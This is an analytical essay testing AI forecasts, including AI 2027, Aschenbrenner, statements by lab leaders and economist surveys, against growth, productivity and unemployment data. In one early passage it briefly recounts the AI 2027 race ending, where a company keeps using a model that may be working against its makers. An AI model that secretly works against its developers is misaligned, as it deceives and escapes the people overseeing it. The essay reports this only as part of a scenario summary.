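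Economists could easily still be split over employment, because a one-point rise in unemployment is common in a mild downturn and, according to the footnote, AI has also created some new jobs. They would find it harder to keep disagreeing about productivity. Output per hour sometimes jumps in a recession because firms lay off their least productive workers first, but total output usually falls or stagnates at the same time. In this scenario, unemployment would rise while GDP grew unusually fast, which an ordinary downturn does not explain.

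Publication delays could keep economists divided for a while. BLS publishes a quarter's productivity figures only after the quarter ends, so the figures available in early October would mostly cover the period before OpenBrain released its cheap model in July. The footnote plausibly describes what economists would think that month. Once they had data for the rest of 2027, by the following spring, most would probably agree that productivity had risen sharply, and AI would be the obvious candidate explanation.

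### Growth in the two endings

The story splits into two endings after October 2027. In the "race" ending, a committee overseeing OpenBrain lets the company keep using a model that may be working against its makers. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the model and then shuts it down. Both endings imply the same things for 2023 to 2026.

Growth becomes extreme in both endings. In the race ending, GDP is already "ballooning" in December 2027, and growth is "stratospheric" by the middle of 2028, after OpenBrain releases its superintelligent model to the public. In the slowdown ending, a superhuman model reaches the public in May 2028 and growth is "stratospheric" by October. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no percentage for either term.

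AI 2027 comes closest to giving a number for economic growth in its discussion of robot factories. In the race ending, both the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs construction and most regulations do not apply. Without outside trade, a zone's economy would double in about a year, and trade with the rest of the economy would make it grow faster. But the zones begin small. If they doubled their output in a year, they would add five percentage points to national growth if they had started at 5% of national output, and thirty if they had started at 30%.

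In both endings, extreme growth follows within months of AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. *AI 2027* therefore fits the late-growth version of short timelines, as Kokotajlo's 2020 argument that growth could stay normal until very late would suggest. Its job figures for October 2027 imply an earlier, smaller rise of a few extra percentage points in productivity growth that year, but this still comes less than a year before transformative AI. If the same sequence ended in 2030 instead of 2027, with the same gap between the first visible gains and full automation, the rise would not show up in the statistics until about 2029 or 2030.

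### How the forecasts compare with events so far

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario with what happened in its first nine months. On quantities such as test scores, revenue and computing power, the group estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged over categories of prediction because nearly half of the individual predictions concern computing power, and it didn't want one topic to dominate. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the one that agents would be unreliable but companies would adopt them anyway.

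| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Uplift in AI research | Rising toward 1.5x in early 2026 | Behind, at about the level first estimated for early 2025 |

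The shortfall in uplift came mainly from a lower starting point. The group now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so uplift at the end of the year only matched the group's original estimate for the start. The evidence is thin and conflicting. A trial by the research organization METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, while the median technical employee in an Anthropic survey reported a 2x uplift in coding. Even if the survey is right, research as a whole would speed up by much less than 2x, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9x by the end of 2026.

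If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it set in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen after 46 months, in early 2029. By the same reasoning, the AI Futures Project puts the passage from full automation of coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both had already moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025.

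Revenue has not lagged, though, so a single pace for everything is a poor guide to productivity. In 2025 FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to parts of *AI 2027*, described how OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual recurring revenue by mid-2027, mostly by selling agents. In the autumn of 2026 it put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $50 billion. It expects $63 billion to $68 billion by the end of the year, and cites reports that OpenAI's managers have mentioned $70 billion or more. *AI 2027* projected $55 billion for the leading company at that point. These are outside estimates, and the accounting behind the $70 billion is unclear, but OpenAI seems likely to beat the scenario's figure.

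If one AI company earns $65 billion, its rivals together earn the same amount, and users get benefits worth one to five times what they pay, AI would be adding 0.4% to 2% to the level of output by the end of 2026. Over four years, that is 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of growth a year, somewhat more than the scenario implied. If national data show no effect, the better defense of *AI 2027* is that effects of this size are hard to detect in such data. Its defenders can't say that AI sold less than expected.

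The group also listed what it would watch during 2026: studies of uplift, AI companies' revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and other benchmarks. It called revenues and valuations "decent indicators of the real-world value that AI is providing". The list includes no productivity statistic. The omission is reasonable if growth comes late, because productivity data would not distinguish a 2027 takeoff from a much later one. But the group therefore never said in advance what productivity figure would change its mind.

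The predicted 30% rise in the stock market covers all of 2026, so it cannot be fully checked until the end of December. From 1990 to 2025, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by more than 30% in only two calendar years, 1995 and 1997. Both years were in the decade when computers finally began to raise productivity, but share prices also rose far beyond what profits later justified. A 30% rise in 2026 would be evidence that investors expect large profits from AI, but not that AI had already made workers more productive. Investors could also expect those profits without expecting transformative AI by 2030.

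### *Situational Awareness* and *What 2026 Looks Like*

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Extending the early growth of AI sales, he also suggested that a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by around the middle of 2026, or about 0.3% of US GDP. If users gained one to five times what they paid, this one company would have added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth since 2022, about the same as the upper part of the range for *AI 2027*.

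Aschenbrenner also gave a reason to expect little economic gain before then. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to fit a limited AI into their operations, but an AI that could join a firm like a new remote employee would need much less. He thought such an AI might arrive before companies had finished adapting to the weaker systems. Most of the gains from the weaker systems would then never appear separately, and economic value would jump. This is close to Kokotajlo's argument about deployment lags, but adds that better AI shortens the lag.

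*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites him as suggesting that growth could reach 30% a year or higher by the end of the decade, and turns this forecast into a path for world GDP. On this path, growth stays at its historical 2.07% through 2026, rises to 15% in 2027, and is 30% from 2028. The data for 2023 to 2026 would therefore look normal, and world output in 2030 would be about two and a half times its 2026 level.

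That path is weak evidence of what Aschenbrenner himself expected for those years. The paper came out in February 2026, when it was already clear that growth had not exploded, and the timing of the jump is the paper's own assumption. In its slower scenario, where full automation takes 20 years, growth departs from its old trend after 2025, a year earlier than in the faster scenario. That order would be odd if the dates came from a theory of when AI affects growth, so they look more like convenient starting points.

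Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), covers 2022 to 2026 year by year. AI assistants become broadly useful only in the final year, which leaves little time for them to affect annual productivity. Someone who read both the scenario and his 2020 essay would have had no reason to expect a productivity boom by 2026.

The AI Futures Project presents the 2021 scenario as a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously, while admitting that the scenario got many things wrong. Its correct predictions include chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out intermediate steps), the use of more computing power to answer each question, American restrictions on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. These were impressive predictions to make before ChatGPT existed. But they are about technology, spending and policy, so they give only limited support to a forecast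 that firms will hand a quarter of remote jobs to AI by October 2027.

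## What laboratory leaders said about growth, output and jobs

The heads of AI companies have also made public forecasts about output, growth and jobs. These are usually a sentence or two in an interview or a post, much shorter than *AI 2027*, and few include both a number and a date.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his best-known claim about output in a January 2025 blog post, which Axios quoted in *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025). Amodei spoke about code at a Council on Foreign Relations event, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), and about unemployment in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In early 2026 he discussed growth and revenue on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, appeared on the same podcast in February 2025,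 in the episode *Satya Nadella*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted his forecast on X, and the news site ForkLog reproduced it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke at an event at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in a radio interview that Fortune (2026) reported.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Statistic | Fallen due? |
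|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Company output | Yes |
| Nadella | February 2025 | "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%" | None | World GDP | No |
| Amodei | March 2025 | In three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Share of code | Yes |
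| Amodei | March 2025 | In twelve months, AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Share of code | Yes |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years (Axios' paraphrase) | May 2030 | Unemployment rate | No |
| Musk | December 2025 | "Double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months" | June 2027 | US GDP | No |
| Musk | December 2025 | "triple-digit is possible in ~5 years" | About the end of 2030 | US GDP | No |
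| Amodei | Early 2026 | "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy" | None | GDP | No |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030" | End of 2029 | AI industry revenue | No |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution", ten times faster | None | None named | No |
| Clark | September 2026 | Taxes from very fast growth could pay for help to displaced workers that is "unimaginable today" | None | GDP, tax revenue | No |

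Altman's is the only claim about output whose deadline has passed. The deadlines for Amodei's claims about code have passed too, but the share of code that AI writes isn't a measure of productivity. Most of the claims contain "may", "could" or "possible", which makes them hard to prove wrong even after the deadline. Nadella was proposing a test that AI would have to pass before he took talk of AGI seriously, not making a forecast.

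### Altman on agents and Amodei on code

Altman was right that companies would start using agents in 2025. The AI Futures Project, grading a similar prediction in *AI 2027*, judged it to be on pace. Whether agents "materially" changed companies' output is harder to say, because he didn't say how many companies he meant or how large a change would count. If one software start-up is enough, the claim is almost certainly true. If he meant companies in general, the official statistics can't show whether he was right. For example, if agents raised output per hour by 10% at firms that account for 2% of all hours worked, national productivity would rise by about 0.2%, too little to pick out from a year's data.

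Amodei's forecast about code was more definite. He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and he used "may" only in his twelve-month forecast. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the figure was true even at Anthropic. Applying the forecast only to Anthropic was already a charitable reading of it. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a scored list of forecasts, marks the claim "False in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

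Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. Cherny was posting on social media about his own product, and he gave no count. The 90% forecast was therefore probably wrong for code in general at its deadline, and it is unclear whether Anthropic itself met either forecast on time.

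Amodei now calls the 90% figure "a very weak criterion" and says that people misread it as a forecast that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. Before companies reached that point, he says, AI might write all the lines of code, then do 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and setting up systems, and then do all of today's tasks while engineers move on to new ones. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all of the software that computers run, yet people don't treat that as a measure of programmers' productivity.

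The gap between how much code AI writes and how much it raises productivity follows from arithmetic that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes a fifth of a programmer's time and AI does 90% of it instantly, the whole job takes 18% less time, so the programmer gets about 22% more done. Amodei similarly estimated that in early 2026 coding models were speeding up work by 15–20% overall, up from maybe 5% six months earlier. He said in May 2026 that if AI did 90% of the entire job, people would do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*).

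Because software developers receive only about 2% of total pay, making all of them 15–20% faster would add about 0.2% to national output. So the forecast about code could have come true everywhere and on time without visibly changing national productivity.

### Amodei on unemployment

Unemployment of 10–20% would be much harder to miss. The one-to-five-year window for Amodei's forecast opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. The rate has hardly moved so far and was 4.2% in June 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with other workers. He did find that firms were hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI. That fits Amodei's other claim, that AI could eliminate half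 of entry-level white-collar jobs, but is still far short of that level.

The end date also depends on which statement the window is counted from. Amodei repeated the claim about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, again with a window of one to five years, as Fortune (2026) reported. Counted from the essay, the window closes in January 2031, but if each repetition restarts the count, the deadline can be postponed indefinitely.

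This claim about jobs also has an implication for productivity. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.2% to 10% while total output, the size of the labor force and hours per worker stay the same. The number of people with work falls from 95.8 to 90 per 100 in the labor force, so output per hour rises by about 6%. If unemployment reaches 20% instead, output per hour rises by about 20%. Spread over four years, these gains would add 1.6 or 4.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

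This calculation assumes that AI does the work of the people who lose their jobs. As with the job losses in *AI 2027*, output would have to keep rising to rule out an ordinary recession. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and nearly 15% in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Forecasts of very fast growth

Musk's forecast of double-digit growth is the easiest to test, because it is unhedged and has a number and a date. He posted it on 24 December 2025, just after official figures showed that US GDP had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable. He didn't say whether he meant growth over a full year or one quarter's growth at an annual rate. The second would take a rise of only 2.4% in the quarter. GDP grew by far more than that in the third quarter of 2020, because businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Over a full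 calendar year, the United States has not grown by 10% since the Second World War.

Musk's record gives little reason to expect him to be right. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a prediction Taylor rates "mostly false".

Amodei's forecast of 10–20% growth has no date, but his other statements suggest he expects it after 2026. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations he was 70–80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. In early 2026 his hunch was that this "country of geniuses" in a data center was one to three years away. He was less sure how soon large revenues would follow. He thought it might take one or two years, and could "even stretch it to five", although he doubted it would take that long. On the slowest path he found plausible, the industry would earn low hundreds of billions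 of dollars in 2028 and trillions by 2030.

Trillions of dollars in AI revenue would not be enough to produce 10% growth. Suppose AI revenue rises from $0.2 trillion in 2028 to $2 trillion in 2030, and users gain between one and five times what they pay. World output is a little over $100 trillion, so AI would add roughly 0.9 to 4.5 percentage points a year to world growth, raising it from the usual 3% to about 4% to 7.5%. Amodei could be right about revenue even if 10% growth came several years later. His view is close to the late-growth version of short timelines, though he expects firms to adopt AI much faster than they adopted any earlier technology.

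Hassabis gives no growth rate, and his comparison is hard to turn into one. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he says that the change would unfold over a decade instead of a century, and that there is a very good chance of AGI within five years. If the Industrial Revolution raised output per person by 0.5% a year for a century, or 65% in total, ten times that gain within a decade would mean growth of about 22% a year. But "ten times the impact" could also mean ten such revolutions, one after another, each multiplying output by 1.65, which would mean growth of 65% a year. Under either reading, the faster growth would begin only when AGI arrives. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 he had spoken of tools that would "supercharge our productivity", but only if everything went well, and had put AGI five to ten years away.

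Clark's remark applies only if growth is very fast, and he does not claim that it will be. He also directed *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of scenarios that Anthropic's economists released in September 2026. By 2030, AI raises US GDP by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32.4% in the extreme one, compared with an economy without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work and growth reaches 15% a year.

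A gain of 32.4% over the four years to 2030 averages about 7 extra percentage points of growth a year. Since growth climbs to 15%, the extra growth in the early years would probably be below that average. For example, AI could add 2 points in 2027, 5 in 2028, 9 in 2029 and 13 in 2030. Data to the end of 2026 would look much the same in all three scenarios. Some economists who reviewed the work thought that the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others said that the modest one understated what the data already show.

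The next table gives a date and a figure that would test each open claim. Where the speaker named no measure, the figure is based on one reasonable interpretation of the claim.

| Claim | When to check | Reading that would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, double-digit growth | Late July 2027, when BEA first estimates second-quarter GDP | US real GDP at least 10% higher than a year earlier |
| Musk, triple-digit growth | Early 2031 | US real GDP doubles within a year; "possible" means that a lower figure would not refute him |
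| Amodei, unemployment | June 2030 | A rate of at least 10% while output is still rising |
| Amodei, AI revenue | Early 2030 | AI companies' combined revenue of at least $2 trillion a year |
| Amodei, 10–20% growth | No date given | Real growth of at least 10% over a calendar year |
| Nadella, benchmark | No date given | World growth of 10%, or 5% in developed countries |
| Hassabis, ten times the Industrial Revolution | Ten years after AGI | No agreed measure |
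| Clark, tax windfall | No date given | Tax revenue growing far faster than usual because GDP is |

### What 10% growth would mean for output per hour

Nadella connects his benchmark directly to productivity. If AI is like the Industrial Revolution, he told Patel, the industries that use it should become more productive and the economy should grow faster. He suggested 10% for the world and 5%, after inflation, for developed countries. (He also said that developed countries' current growth of about 2% would be zero after inflation. That is a mistake, since the usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation.)

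Growth in output per hour depends on what happens to hours:

growth in output per hour = (1 + GDP growth) ÷ (1 + growth in hours) − 1

If GDP grows by 10% in a year and hours worked don't change, economy-wide output per hour also grows by 10%. If hours fall by 5% because AI has replaced some workers, output per hour grows by 15.8%.

The headline BLS figure would rise even more, because it leaves out government and nonprofit institutions, whose measured output would barely grow if hours were flat. The nonfarm business sector produces about three quarters of GDP, so its output would have to rise by about 13% to bring GDP growth to 10%. With flat hours, its labor productivity would also rise by about 13%, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019. By the same method, Nadella's 5% for a developed country would mean that U.S. productivity grew by nearly 7%.

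Growth like that would stand out in the statistics within a few quarters, even without a careful study, and ordinary revisions would not remove it.

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

All of these people, or their companies, profit when customers and investors expect a lot from AI. Amodei gave his unemployment warning after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's new models, according to Axios. A warning that AI will replace half of entry-level office workers is also a claim to employers that AI can do those workers' jobs. But in the same interview, Amodei proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue and pointed out that it was against his own financial interest.

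McCrory's essay is better evidence that commercial interest does not dictate everything these companies say. He works for Amodei, and his analysis draws on 18 months of Anthropic's own economic research, yet he doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. He also notes that there is no occupation on the government's list for which Claude can handle every task. Anthropic might benefit from reassuring the public too, but its head of economics and its chief executive are plainly giving different messages.

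Unlike outsiders, the leaders see models before release and know how fast sales are growing. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annual revenue went from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. His record on capabilities is also fairly good. In 2023 he predicted that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and Patel thinks he was right. But Patel had assumed that such an AI could automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hasn't. A leader can therefore know how good the next model will be without knowing how quickly a business such as an insurance company will reorganize around it.

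The leaders' spending is a useful check on their statements. Amodei explained that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He will not buy enough computing power for that, because the company would then go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion. Patel thought this caution suited someone who believed the trillions were ten years away, but someone 80% sure of the faster path would still be foolish to accept a 20% chance of ruin. Amodei's purchases do show that he takes seriously the possibility of a delay of a year or more, which he tends to leave out of his shorter public statements.

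Nadella was even more cautious. Patel asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion rather than $800 billion if 10% world growth was possible within a few years. Nadella answered that supply has to stay roughly in line with what customers will pay for, so he watches revenue from the use of AI.

There is also a selection effect, which Taylor notes about forecasts in general. People who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be those who expect the most from AI, and most of the 2025 predictions on her list overestimated AI. Journalists also favor striking claims, since "20% of people don't have jobs" makes a better headline than a 15–20% speed-up in programming.

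## What economists and forecasting panels expected

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect much smaller and later gains than the heads of AI companies do. Most assume that AI will make some existing tasks cheaper, not that it will soon do nearly all cognitive work. Their forecasts are therefore a reasonable benchmark for what productivity statistics should show if timelines are long.

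### Forecasts since 2023

In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could raise annual US labor productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for the ten years after businesses widely adopt it. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, summarizes this forecast and thirteen others. Cunningham notes that Briggs and Kodnani relied on a historical pattern in which productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses use the technology.

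In a later article, Goldman Sachs predicts that AI will have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027. It expects AI to add 0.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth by 2034, much less than 1.5 points. One reason is that the bank's ordinary forecasts already include some technological progress, so adding all of AI's contribution would count part of it twice. Another is that underlying productivity growth has been slowing.

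OECD economists estimated in 2024 that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth over the next decade, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. In 2025 they widened the labor productivity range to 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries well placed to use AI, such as the United States. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the OECD's 2026 estimates are 0.2 to 0.4 points if firms adopt AI slowly, and up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and also becomes more capable. These are ten-year averages, and the OECD doesn't say when the gains would become visible.

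The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a lower forecast in September 2025. Its method resembles Acemoglu's, but the group assumes that AI affects about 10% of GDP and that savings on labor costs grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. In the forecast, AI raises productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Its contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

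| Forecast | Size of the gain | When it begins | Implied effect up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year on US labor productivity, for ten years | After widespread adoption; first measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 | None that anyone could measure |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 points a year on US labor productivity | No start year; an average over the next decade | Up to 1.3 points a year if the gains come evenly, less if adoption starts slowly |
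| Penn Wharton | 1.5% in total by 2035 | Builds up to a peak in 2032 | Less than 0.2 points a year |

In the middle case, the revenue figures in *AI 2027* implied that AI would add an average of 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2023 to 2026, and about 0.4 points in 2026 alone. Penn Wharton's forecast implied nearly the same productivity data through 2025, and the OECD's upper figure, if applied from the start, implied a larger gain than *AI 2027* did. Forecasts consistent with long timelines therefore also included some gain from AI, and before 2027 they overlap with what at least one well-known short-timeline forecast implied.

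### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

None of these forecasts gives a growth rate for a world in which AI advances much faster than the forecasters assumed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked for one. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. It took about eight hours to complete, and the researchers paid the economists, AI experts and superforecasters by the hour.

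Surveys avoid some of the selection effect in public predictions because researchers choose whom to ask. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted (3%) finished the survey. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region changed them little.

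Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and estimated how likely each was to be the closest match.

| Scenario | Research and office work | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
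| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells; AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis can drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | AI compresses years of research into months or days and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

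The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario comes close to transformative AI by the end of 2030, but it also requires very capable robots, so someone with short timelines could still give it a low probability.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The AI experts gave rapid progress 16%, the superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. Economists and AI experts therefore differ much less in this survey than the public statements of laboratory leaders would suggest. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress 20%, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey. Opinion may have changed between the two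 surveys, or the difference may arise because the panels consist of different people.

### Growth under each scenario

The participants then forecast economic statistics for each scenario. The table below gives the economists' median answers, with their overall forecasts in the last column. Growth figures labeled 2030 are annual averages for 2025 to 2029, and those labeled 2050 are averages for 2045 to 2049.

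| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2030** | | | | |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity growth | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Labor force participation | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| **2050** | | | | |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity growth | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
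| TFP growth | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Labor force participation | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. It would probably fall even without AI as the population ages, so only part of the decline is due to AI.

Forecast growth under rapid AI progress is high but has precedents. The United States last averaged more than 3.5% GDP growth over ten years from 1992 to 2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. The AI experts expected somewhat more. Their median forecasts under rapid progress were GDP growth of 3.7% for 2025 to 2029 and 5.3% for 2045 to 2049, and labor productivity growth of 4.0% and 5.0% for the same periods.

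### How much growth data could reveal about AI progress

Whether growth data can distinguish rapid from slower AI progress depends on how far apart the forecasts are compared with the uncertainty around each. Karger and colleagues asked economists for low, median and high estimates of GDP growth, then combined the answers into one distribution for rapid progress and one for slow and moderate progress combined. The distributions are centered only about one percentage point apart, at roughly 3.4% and 2.4%, and they are wide, with standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points.

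If both distributions are roughly normal (bell-shaped), these figures give a likelihood ratio for any observed growth rate. The last column starts from the economists' average belief of 14%.

| Average GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Likelihood ratio, rapid progress against slow or moderate | Belief in rapid progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.56 | 8% |
| 2.5% | 0.62 | 9% |
| 4.0% | 1.3 | 18% |
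| 6.0% | 10 | 61% |

On the economists' assumptions, five years of ordinary growth would lower their probability of rapid progress only from 14% to about 9%. Very fast growth would be much stronger evidence for rapid progress than ordinary growth would be against it. Even a slump would not push the likelihood ratio for rapid progress much below 0.5, because the wide range of outcomes they expect under rapid progress includes bad ones. Some economists mentioned social unrest, war or a mass exit from the workforce as possible results of very capable AI.

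The distributions combine each economist's own uncertainty with the disagreement between economists, so a person with a firm view of how rapid progress would affect growth could learn more from the data than this table implies.

The data to the end of 2026 are even less informative, and the survey has no forecasts for 2026 alone, so any figure for that year is an extrapolation. In the survey, labor productivity grows 1.2 percentage points a year faster under rapid progress than under slow progress, or 6 points in total from 2025 to 2029. Most of 2025 was over when the survey began, so nearly all of the difference has to come in the last four years. If the annual gap widens in equal steps, it would be 0.6 points in 2026, 1.2 in 2027, 1.8 in 2028 and 2.4 in 2029. If it doubles every year, it would be 0.4 points in 2026. If it begins only in 2027, as Goldman Sachs's timing would suggest, there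 would be no gap in 2026. A gap of 0.6 points in one year is well within the usual revisions to quarterly data and smaller than many ordinary fluctuations.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In Cunningham's table of estimates, the "annual excess growth" from AI ranges from 0.07% for Acemoglu to 30% for Epoch AI's GATE model. Not all of the entries are comparable, because some are gains in TFP, others are gains in labor productivity, and the two highest are total growth rates, which include growth that would have happened without AI. These differences hardly matter for a figure of 30%, but they do matter for the many estimates between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

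Karger and colleagues quote his explanation for the range: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters who expect little growth do so mainly because they expect limited AI, and that they would raise their forecasts if they expected AGI soon. If he is right, it is hard to believe both that AGI is imminent and that growth will stay modest. Economists' low forecasts would also not be evidence against explosive growth after AGI, because those forecasts are about a world without AGI.

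The surveyed economists disagreed more about how fast GDP would grow in a given scenario than about which scenario would happen, judging by the effect on their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid AI progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, an economist at 20% should expect overall growth only 0.13 points higher than one at 6.7%. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress differ much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%. Karger and colleagues estimate that disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16% of the total variance in the GDP forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

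This reply has limits, some of which Karger and colleagues point out. The rapid scenario has no upper bound, so one economist may have imagined AI that barely qualifies while another imagined far more capable AI. Their disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics. Few participants hold views as extreme as those of some people at AI companies. Disagreement about AI could matter little in this calculation only because most participants thought that even rapid progress would change growth by about one percentage point. Among people who expect AGI to bring 20% growth, the same difference in probability, between 6.7% and 20%, would shift the overall forecast by more than two points.

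However, the result is a problem for Cunningham's explanation. When Karger and colleagues described AI that surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist still forecast growth of 3.3%. In GATE, growth reaches 12% with only 40% of tasks automated, even after the modelers added several frictions. Economists who accept the rapid scenario and people who accept GATE disagree about an economic question, which is how much of AI's ability firms would use and how quickly.

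### Whether economists underestimate rapid progress

One objection to the survey is that 3.3% growth is far too low for the world it describes. If AI can do most work as cheaply and reliably as people, then, as in GATE, labor is no longer scarce and growth could be much faster. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham also summarizes, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year.

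The forecasts for 2050 are harder to defend than those for 2030. Slow adoption can explain why growth would average only 3.3% from 2025 to 2029, since AI reaches the required level only at the end of that period or later, but it does not easily explain growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, after firms have had at least fourteen years to adapt. The economists also expected wide use of the technology under rapid progress, with a median forecast that generative AI will assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, up from about 3% in 2024.

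Some of the 2030 forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Under rapid progress, labor force participation falls from 62.6% to 59.3% in five years, and unemployment rises from about 4% to 6%. If the adult population grows by 0.5% a year, the number of people with jobs shrinks by about 1% a year. Output per worker would have to rise by more than 4% a year for GDP to grow by 3.3%, but the economists' median forecast for labor productivity growth is 3.2%. The gap of about one percentage point suggests that some economists adjusted each statistic a little without checking whether the changes were consistent, although medians from separate questions don't have to agree and hours per worker could change.

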